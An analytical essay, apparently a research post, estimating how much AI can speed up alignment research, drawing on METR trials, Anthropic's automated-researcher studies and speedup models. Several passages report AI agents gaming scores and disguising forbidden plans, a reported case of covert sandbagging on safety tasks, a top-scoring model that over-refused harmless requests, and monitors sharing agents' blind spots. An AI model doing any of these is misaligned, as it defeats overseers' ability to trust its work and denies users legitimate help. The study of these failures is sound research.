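In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner scored his ten research areas on their need for compute and six other factors, with higher scores where AI can speed up the work more easily. He then weighted the seven factors by how much he thought they mattered.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average |
|---|---|---|---|
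| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted total | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Among the safety areas, tests for dangerous capabilities score highest at 5.93. AI control, which tries to prevent harm from systems that may be misaligned, scores 5.78, interpretability 5.53 and scalable oversight 4.76. Alignment theory scores lowest of all ten areas at 4.04, because it depends on insight and progress is very hard to recognize. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, scores highest overall at 7.35.

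The compute factor hides how much the areas differ in their need for judgement. Alignment theory scores 10 out of 10 on compute, which supplies 72% of its weighted points. Without that factor, its score falls to 1.6. The safety average also falls, to 4.0, while the capabilities average rises to 7.3, so the gap between the two averages more than doubles.

Wehner spent about a week on the project, skimming papers and reading AI-written reports on each area's daily work. He gave his own judgement more weight than the AI models' ratings. For the insight factor, he also had an AI model rate ten papers per area. He warns that the results are sensitive to the weights. A reader also pointed out that breakthroughs in capabilities, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, may need as much creativity as safety research does.

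The scores also cannot be converted into a human share. They only rank the areas, so an area that scores 8 would not necessarily speed up twice as much as one that scores 4. Wehner left out the human bottlenecks within the research process and the effects of partial automation, and a ceiling depends on both. Wehner also left out how easily people can divide up the work and the possibility that researchers move to other areas.

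He proposes interviewing researchers about the tasks they do and the percentage of time each takes. In his one pilot interview, it worked better to ask about a specific period, such as the last project, and to avoid abstract scales such as 1-to-10 ratings.

### Waiting for experiments

Parts of research other than human judgement also stay slow. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives some idea of how much these other delays matter in capabilities research. In March 2024, its interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee. Each copy had that person's skills and thought 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times as much cognitive labour, but computing power for experiments grew no faster than usual.

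| Researcher | Progress at the usual pace | Time needed with the copies | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2x to 2.5x |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3x |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20x |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5x to 3.3x |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5x to 10x |

The copies also choose the problems and interpret the results, so no human step slows them down. Even so, three of the five estimates in the table are below 4x, and most of the researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. The fourth researcher expected the first three years' worth of progress to go ten times as fast before the pace dropped. The sample was small and came from the interviewers' own networks, and the researchers stressed how uncertain they were.

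The interviews also help explain what happened to the parameter-decomposition team. Small experiments are limited mostly by the time it takes to code them, so faster coding helps a great deal. In large experiments, the run itself takes much of the time. Researchers cannot always use small experiments instead, because some methods work only at scale. One interviewee gave the example of training from human feedback, which improves GPT-3 but may do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2.

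Alignment research usually needs less compute, so these delays should be shorter, but Carlsmith describes an exception. If ordinary pre-training tends to produce models that scheme against their developers, researchers may have to try many different forms of pre-training, and each trial could be very expensive.

Even moderate run times can limit how much sooner results arrive. Suppose the deception study originally took 140 hours, with 100 hours of the researcher's work and 40 of waiting. If AI does everything else instantly, the 35 hours of human steps and 40 of waiting remain, so she gets her answer 1.9 times sooner. Her output over a year could still rise to as much as 2.9 times its earlier level if she works on another study while she waits, unless that study depends on the answer to this one.

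Better judgement can also reduce the waiting. One of Forethought's interviewees counted any experiment that answers a misguided question as a kind of bug, which the researcher often notices only after seeing the results. Avoiding such experiments would save a lot of computing time, and in human-directed assistance that judgement has to come from people.

### A method from biomedical research

Biomedical researchers have made the kind of task-by-task estimate that alignment lacks. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divided a project into nine tasks, from reviewing the literature to publication. They collected 20 reported speedups from 16 publications and used them to choose a factor for present AI (2x for everything) and for highly advanced AI (100x for cognitive work and 25x for laboratory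 work). Some time cannot be shortened, because cells and tumours grow at their own pace. Their formula is:

total time = (compressible time / acceleration) + non-compressible time

One estimate is for a hypothetical 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work, including three months of fixed biological delays. Present AI would shorten the project to 19.5 months, a speedup of 1.8x. Advanced AI would shorten it to 3.6 months, a speedup of 10x, and the fixed delays would then make up 83% of the total. If everything else took no time, the speedup would be 12x.

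This approach lets experts dispute one number at a time. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior researchers to compare the estimates with projects they had led themselves. Those projects lasted 72 months on average, and 73% of that time went to cognitive tasks, close to the 67% in the example. All seven who rated experiment design thought a 100x speedup was too high, and seven of eight thought the same for generating hypotheses. The researchers found large speedups more plausible for preparing manuscripts, though all eight expected the scientific community's slow adoption of new tools to be at least a moderate limit.

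The example describes something close to full automation, since its 100x speedup also applies to choosing hypotheses and interpreting results. If people instead kept a fifth of the cognitive work and did it at their usual speed, that work alone would take 4.8 months, longer than the biological delays. The project would then take about 8.4 months, and the overall speedup would fall from 10x to 4.3x.

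An alignment version could start with projects finished before coding agents became useful. It would need separate figures for people's time on each task and for time spent waiting, and it should include projects that moved from small models to large ones. Code histories and computing logs would show when much of the coding was done and how long the experiments ran. Thinking time leaves no such record, so the researchers would have to estimate the human share largely from memory.

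## Whether AI can shorten or take over the human steps

The ceilings so far assume that people choose, interpret and evaluate as slowly as they did before AI. AI could help a person reach a judgement sooner, which raises g in the formula. It could also make the judgement itself, in which case the ceiling no longer applies to that step because the step is no longer human.

For the 100-hour deception study, with everything else instantaneous and no review, the possible gains are:

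| Human step | Hours | Ceiling if it takes half as long | Ceiling if AI takes it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 10 | 3.3x | 4x |
| Interpretation | 15 | 3.6x | 5x |
| Evaluation | 10 | 3.3x | 4x |

The maximum speedup is 2.9x if selection, evaluation and interpretation all take as long as before. If AI took over selection and interpretation, only the ten hours of evaluation would remain and the maximum would rise to 10x, but AI would then be doing most of the human steps. The best evidence that AI can take over any of these steps comes from projects with a measurable target.

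### Automating the choice of method

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the April project in which agents closed 97% of the gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model, while two researchers closed 23%. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a workspace, a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored its ideas. People gave each copy a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data.

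Without those hints, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. The agents did much worse under closer direction, when people prescribed a fixed sequence of generating ideas, planning and coding, than when they could run small tests before committing to large ones.

The best method closed 94% of the gap on mathematics tasks the agents had not seen and 47% on coding tasks. The second-best closed 75% on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. Anthropic tested only the best method on its own larger models, and it produced no statistically significant improvement in Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might compensate for weak research taste, in which case the main bottleneck would shift from generating ideas to evaluating them.

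*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested a similar approach in August on ten alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks, privacy violations, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For each failure, the agents trained a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, to do better on three to five public benchmarks.

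Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance the method closed. It was a geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

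According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the failure in almost every test with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another.

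For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 methods covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours per idea. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. The best proposal was well above that average, since Anthropic says the agents' best method beat it by only 20%.

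The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The geometric mean also heavily penalizes untested ideas, because missing one benchmark cancels the gains on all the others. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The study therefore does not provide an estimate of research speedup, which would require people to work on the same problem with the same freedom to run experiments.

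In a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas helped as starting points. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups performed about equally well. For jailbreaks, giving the five agents in a team five different human ideas did not help either. Those teams explored more widely at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods.

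The result shows that the agents did not need a person to choose among published ideas. It does not show that human ideas are useless, because all these agents could read the same literature survey. The best human proposal for deception and the winning AI method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly. The agents could then refine that idea through repeated tests, which the researcher could not do.

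The survey gave every agent a broad range of methods from the beginning, which may also explain why different starting points helped in April but not in August.

### Choosing what to measure

The August agents chose the methods, but people selected the failures to work on, assembled the benchmarks and decided which side effects would disqualify a method. For each benchmark they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the test elicited the intended behaviour.

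That work did not grow with the number of experiments. Even with six benchmarks for each failure, including the hidden one, the reading totals about 3,000 items, or fewer than two for each of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. By contrast, human effort in Liang's model rises in proportion to output.

The choice of benchmarks largely determined whether the methods were useful. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three larger teams, giving each a different benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but on average their winning methods barely changed results on unseen benchmarks.

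Chen and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmark would lead to methods that generalise, and recommend using as many as possible. Using more benchmarks can replace some of the judgement needed to choose one, but someone still has to build them and recognise failures that none of them covers.

AI seems weaker at the parts of research that depend on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on model capabilities, included tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments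 and did worse than people.

Designing an evaluation is similar to the researcher's task of deciding what counts as deception. The METR result suggests that current models cannot take over that decision, but it gives little evidence of how much they could help her make it. A literature survey like the one in the August study could save her days of reading while leaving her to choose the problem. Chen and colleagues tested how useful the survey was to other agents, but not to people.

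frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, proposes a similar division of labour. AI would take over tasks with a numerical, easily checked result, and people would spend the time saved on describing threats, designing metrics and interpreting surprising results. This would raise output most in areas that already have good metrics. If progress depends on inventing a metric, the gain is limited to the extra hours people can spend on it.

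### Interpreting what the agents find

During the August runs, the agents interpreted every score themselves and decided what to try next. This was usually simple because a higher score was better. It was harder to tell whether a score was genuine and what the pattern of scores meant.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 research records, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Some records showed more than one kind of cheating.

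The April agents had found cleverer tricks. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignored the weak supervisor. Another was supposed to have the model predict whether code worked, but ran the code instead. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

Checking for such tricks is part of interpretation, and AI did much of it in August. A monitor scanned all the records, and Claude Opus 4.8 read the suspicious ones in full to confirm what had happened. A person could not have read them all in a reasonable time. But the agents under investigation were also copies of Opus 4.8, so the checker may have shared their blind spots. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, and warns that future models might not.

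Higher benchmark scores did not always come with better behaviour in an audit, and the agents' work did not explain why. Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit four deception methods from different points on the leaderboard, on a scale where 10 is the worst behaviour. The untrained model scored 7.5 and a method near the bottom of the leaderboard scored 8.1, so a small benchmark gain could accompany worse behaviour. The winner had a far higher benchmark score than a method near the middle, but did no better in the audit given the margin of error (5.7 against 5.4).

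Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations but do not choose between them. The benchmarks may stop predicting behaviour above a certain point, the small models may have little room left to improve, or the gains may continue too slowly for four methods to reveal them. The agents had no reason to look for an explanation, because their own score was still rising.

AI could still make a person much faster at this kind of work. In the deception study, agents could list possible reasons for the fall from 30 lies to 12 and run an experiment to test each one. If the researcher then needed five hours instead of 15, the ceiling would rise from 2.9x to 4x. She would still be interpreting the result as long as she could notice if the list left out the right explanation. METR's fixed-task pilot cannot show whether newer models help in this way, because its participants only had to reduce a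 running time.

### Why evaluation is hard to hand over

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that safety assessments could be convincing but wrong even without sabotage. This warning applies mainly to evaluation. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving contrast fuzzy tasks with crisp ones, such as proving a theorem, whose results experts can check and agree on. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as recognising a bus in a photograph. They are concerned about the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise because human judgement of them is systematically flawed. An example is combining a body of research into an estimate of whether the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals.

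Their argument starts from the premise that alignment researchers have to rely on proxies. Nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so researchers use honesty tests, audits and experiments on weaker models. The Anthropic studies support this. The single-benchmark methods improved one proxy without improving related ones, and the best April method worked on small models but had no measurable effect on Sonnet 4. The gains from the August methods did carry over to hidden benchmarks, audits and larger models, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these are proxies too.

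Someone then has to judge what a proxy shows about the real danger, and the second premise is that this judgement is fuzzy. In the August study, people made most of these judgements before the search began. For example, they decided that lying under pressure and lying on instruction were different failures, so a single fix need not cure both. They also had to decide how much damage to a model's other abilities was acceptable. Their check for this damage could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points, and measured instruction-following fell in all ten main runs.

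These judgements were good enough to produce methods that generalised on all ten failures, so human judgement of proxies is not always badly flawed. However, these failures were well known, and researchers had been publishing tests for them for years. The study is much weaker evidence that human judgement would be good enough for a failure that researchers have only just discovered, or one that appears only when a model works alone for days.

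The third premise is that human approval does not show that research is correct. If developers train agents to produce work that reviewers approve, the agents' remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. AI systems can also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. For example, Bowkis et al. imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model that it is being tested.

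The August study did not test this directly, because it chose the winning methods by benchmark score rather than human approval. It did show how strong optimisation exploits weaknesses in a score. In an additional experiment, agents trained a 32-billion-parameter model against all ten failures at once. The highest-scoring submission scored 48, more than twice the 22 of the best acceptable one, but it refused more harmless requests than the untrained model. It was rejected under a rule that people had set in advance, which 69 of the 73 rejected submissions broke. Without that rule, the search would have selected a model that looked safer partly because it was less willing to help.

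People caught this flaw because they had expected it, but the premise concerns flaws they do not expect. The experiment therefore demonstrates the mechanism but does not show how often it would cause a careful reviewer to miss a flaw.

The final premise is that some errors may appear only after deployment. In most sciences, researchers can correct mistakes in later work. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an ether, for example, and physicists eventually gave up the idea because of experiments and new theory. An alignment team that wrongly declares a powerful model safe may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

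Anthropic's results on this question are mixed. Before anyone relied on the April method, the trial on Sonnet 4 showed that it did not carry over, so testing on a larger model can expose some errors safely. In the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But that audit covered only the ten chosen failures, and the team did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. A model that behaved well only in audits could have produced the same result.

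Bowkis and his co-authors add that a safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all would miss the model if it were false, the chance is at least 5%. AI-written studies may share more assumptions than human-written ones because the same model produces them. In the August study, Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, looked for cheating and ran the audits.

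Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to evaluate fuzzy work. Bowkis et al. consider this kind of generalisation one of two leading approaches, along with scalable oversight. But they object that measuring whether skill on checkable tasks carries over to a fuzzy task requires a way to evaluate the fuzzy task itself. Until someone solves that problem, handing evaluation to AI would save human time, but researchers would not know whether the AI's judgement is as good as a person's.

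### Nominal and reliable speedup

A team can therefore speed up in two different senses. Its nominal speedup is how many times faster it finishes studies. Its reliable speedup is how many times faster it gains correct conclusions, after subtracting the harm from wrong ones:

reliable speedup = nominal speedup × (value per study with AI / value per study before AI)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of the researcher's conclusions were right before AI, and that this stays the same if she spends the full 35 hours on the human steps. If she relies on AI summaries to cut interpretation to five hours and evaluation to two, 70% of her conclusions are right. If she spends only 3.5 hours on all the human steps, mostly approving recommendations, 60% are right. AI does the rest of each study in 6.5 hours, and she spends no separate time on review.

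| Hours on human steps | Nominal speedup | Correct conclusions | Reliable speedup if wrong conclusions are worthless | Reliable speedup if each wrong conclusion cancels a right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 2.4x | 90% | 2.4x | 2.4x |
| 17 | 4.3x | 70% | 3.3x | 2.1x |
| 3.5 | 10x | 60% | 6.7x | 2.5x |

If wrong conclusions only waste time, the faster approaches are still worthwhile. If each wrong conclusion misleads other researchers enough to cancel out a correct result, the nominal tenfold speedup is worth hardly more than the careful approach's 2.4x. If a single wrong conclusion could lead to the release of a dangerous model, the average value of a study is a poor guide, because many correct studies might not make up for the harm.

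AI can also make research more reliable. The August agents had to describe each method before seeing its result, so they couldn't invent a justification afterwards, and a separate monitor compared the description with the code. If such checks raised the researcher's share of correct conclusions from 90% to 95% while she kept the full 35 hours, her reliable speedup would be 2.5x to 2.7x, slightly above the nominal figure.

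Time records measure only the nominal speedup. To estimate the reliable speedup, a team could choose some finished studies at random and have people repeat the interpretation and evaluation in full. Bowkis and co-authors suggest two further tests. In one, researchers give agents the records of completed projects whose outcomes the agents could not have learned in training, then compare the agents' work with what people did. In the other, an agent hides errors in a collection of papers and reviewers try to find them.

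A hidden-error test would also cover deliberate underperformance, which their main argument leaves aside. frmsaul points to an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra had already covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. Planting errors can measure how often reviewers miss the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant, but reviewers could miss unfamiliar kinds more often.

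## Speedups measured at AI companies and what they show about alignment research

People still direct research at the leading AI companies, so the speedups there can test the estimated ceilings on how much AI can speed up human-directed research. Suppose AI lets a company's researchers achieve as much as they would by working four times faster without it, while people still do all the human steps at their old speed. If extra experiments cannot replace thought, those steps took at most a quarter of the original time. A 10x speedup would mean they took at most a tenth, and a 1.5x speedup at most two thirds.

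Published figures range from a slowdown in early 2025 to 12x in an October 2026 staff poll. AI improved a great deal between those dates, but the figures also measure different quantities, and only some of them can be used to test a ceiling on the speedup.

### METR's trials with software developers

The best-known measurement is now mainly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

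METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Those are speedups of about 1.2x and 1.04x, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

METR considers even these results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand, and another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Developers who did other work while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken them. METR thinks the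 true speedup was probably higher than it measured.

Even an accurate result would not have tested whether overall speedup has a ceiling. The trials timed coding tasks that the developers had already chosen, and Amdahl's law sets no limit on how much AI can speed up such tasks.

In its spring 2026 survey of technical workers, METR also asked how much AI increased the value of their work at different times. The median respondent estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. In March 2025, METR was also running its trial, which found a slowdown. The survey covered different people and measured value rather than time, but the contrast is a reason to discount self-reported speedups, including those at AI companies.

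### The fourfold figure of spring 2026

Anthropic publishes its staff's estimates of AI speedups in system cards, which describe the testing of each new model. The survey for Claude Opus 4.5 had fewer than 20 respondents. The median gain was 2x and the mean was over 3x, according to a thread that wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong. One reader there replied that they basically didn't believe it.

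For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 4x, based on a Slack poll of 130 people. Anthropic wrote that it took the number seriously and that the number matched its own experience of the model. But in the same card, Anthropic put the effect on its overall progress "well short of" a doubling and described the gains as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Kwa quotes this passage.

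Greenblatt, in his essay for Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had not published the question its staff answered or how long they had thought about it. If 4x meant serial labour acceleration, he would expect AI to automate coding fully in about 1.3 years instead of four. His own low-confidence estimates were 1.55x for all technical work and 1.75x for research engineering alone. He believed Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would put the speedup closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

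Greenblatt's conversion turns a labour acceleration of 1.55x into overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's "well short of" a doubling. Anthropic's staff may also have answered the poll accurately but reported their gains in speed, which respondents to METR's survey put higher than their gains in value. Gains in speed are current-work acceleration, which can be far above any ceiling on the useful speedup.

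In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because it was small, its answer options were coarse, its questions were badly framed, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but based on other evidence.

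Anthropic's remark about execution and judgement is more informative about the ceilings than its 4x figure. It describes the situation assumed in Amdahl's law, where AI speeds up the engineering while people choose and interpret at nearly their old pace. But a 1.55x speedup is possible with any human share of the work up to about 65%, so we can't tell from the spring figures how close the company was to a limit.

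### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published a much more thorough measurement on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

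The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so the analysis could include models that Anthropic never released. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

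The estimate falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that without the unreleased models, the results could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

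The share of the acceleration that came from AI is less certain than the acceleration's size. METR tentatively put the share at 80%, but it had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

Scores on an index can rise faster without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its own index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. That acceleration was almost as large as the new one, and agents were not yet doing much research. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the new acceleration mostly comes on top of the earlier one. But METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress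 during that period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

Anthropic had reached a similar estimate in private. Brinsa reports that in August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

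METR's finding on bottlenecks is the most directly relevant to the ceilings. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR would presumably have noticed if slow human judgement were already holding Anthropic back. However, Anthropic redacted the details of the analysis, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR expected people to keep up or AI to take over more of their decisions. If AI did take over more decisions, research could continue to accelerate even if human-directed assistance had a low ceiling.

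The redactions also affect the other conclusions. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The public version still suggests that people remain important. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, and the researchers METR interviewed saw only "signs of life" that it might soon do so.

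### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour speedup

METR's figure is for progress, while the ceilings calculated earlier are for labour. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the company's progress.

Like Greenblatt, Cotra assumes that AI assistance speeds up only the part of progress that comes from better algorithms. For overall progress to go twice as fast, that part has to go 2.5 times as fast if it normally accounts for two thirds of progress, and three times as fast if it accounts for half. She uses a range of 2x to 3x because both METR's estimate and the share due to AI are uncertain.

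She also treats labour and experiment compute as equally important, so if compute does not speed up, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Labour therefore has to go 4 to 9 times faster to make progress 2 to 3 times faster.

Cotra's figure then rises to about 10x, because the faster pace gets harder to sustain as the easy discoveries run out. Before AI, hiring and growing compute made up for this. Hiring cannot suddenly double in pace, so AI has to provide an ever larger speedup to maintain the faster rate. Cotra calls the 10x figure very uncertain.

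She notes that it agrees surprisingly well with informal polls in which Anthropic's staff put their speedup at about 12x. This agreement is weak support, since METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought, and a poll in October may have the same ambiguity as the one in March. Staff who estimate how much longer their present tasks would take by hand could easily answer 12x while getting three or four times as much value.

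Cotra's calculation also assumes that labour can make up for scarce compute according to a Cobb-Douglas function, in which the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute is 1. This elasticity may differ from the one between human judgement and experiments. The table shows how much the Cobb-Douglas assumption affects the speedup needed at the start, before discoveries become harder. Its figures assume that AI caused 80% of the extra progress, that algorithms normally account for two thirds of progress, and that labour and compute mattered equally before AI.

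| Overall progress compared with the earlier pace | Algorithmic progress due to AI | Labour speedup needed if σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.5x | 2.8x | 2.4x | 2.2x | 2.1x |
| 1.9x | 2.1x | impossible | 6.1x | 4.3x | 3.6x |
| 3x | 3.4x | impossible | 52x | 12x | 7.2x |

If σ is 0.5, algorithmic progress can at most double in speed, however fast people work, because the supply of chips limits experiments. A firmly established 1.9x speedup would therefore be evidence against a σ that low. METR's range is too wide to provide that evidence, since it includes 1.4x, which is consistent with every value in the table.

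The staff polls would not settle the matter either, even if they were accurate. Under Cotra's assumptions, labour that is 12 times faster should at first make algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast, which is more than the 2 to 3 times she infers from METR's figure. She would attribute the difference to discoveries becoming harder. An elasticity of 0.7 would explain it equally well, because 12 times the labour would then make algorithms improve only 2.5 times as fast. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need a separate, reliable measurement of the labour speedup.

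Anthropic's code output provides a rough check on Cotra's figure. If the eightfold increase that Kwa analysed had become 20-fold by October, the speedup from coding would be about 4.5x under his square-root rule. A total speedup of 10x would then require all the other work, including the human steps, to go five times faster as well, so faster coding alone can't easily explain Cotra's figure.

### Whether Anthropic has passed the ceiling

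Taken literally, a labour speedup of 4.3x means that human steps took at most 23% of the original time, and a speedup of 10x means at most 10%. These shares are lower than most estimates for alignment research. Capabilities research may need less judgement, since researchers can see at once from benchmarks whether a change has helped. Extra experiments may also have replaced some of the judgement, which would raise the maximum speedup.

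Anthropic's research may also no longer be purely human-directed. The company reported in September that Claude already led 26 percent of its research and development work. If leading a project includes deciding what to try next and interpreting the results, AI has taken over some of the human steps, and a speedup above the ceiling would not be surprising. The ceiling would still apply to the projects that people lead, but METR's index measures all of the company's research together.

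OpenAI's September figures are some evidence of how closely people still steer the work. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would mean 4.1 times the original labour, but only as a parallel acceleration, which is like adding workers rather than making each one faster.

OpenAI also counted how often people stepped in on longer tasks, but the maximum speedup depends on how long they spent helping. For a task that would have taken six hours by hand, ten minutes of help is a review overhead of about 3% and limits the speedup to 36x, while an hour of help limits it to 6x. OpenAI's count does not distinguish between these cases, and neither limit accounts for the time people spent deciding which tasks to give the agents.

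### From capabilities research to alignment research

METR measured acceleration on tasks with clear, checkable answers, and it cautions that progress on less well-defined work may differ. Some alignment projects also have checkable results. In Anthropic's August study, for example, agents received a benchmark score for every training method they tried. But alignment research also needs many new evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's researchers considered none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful.

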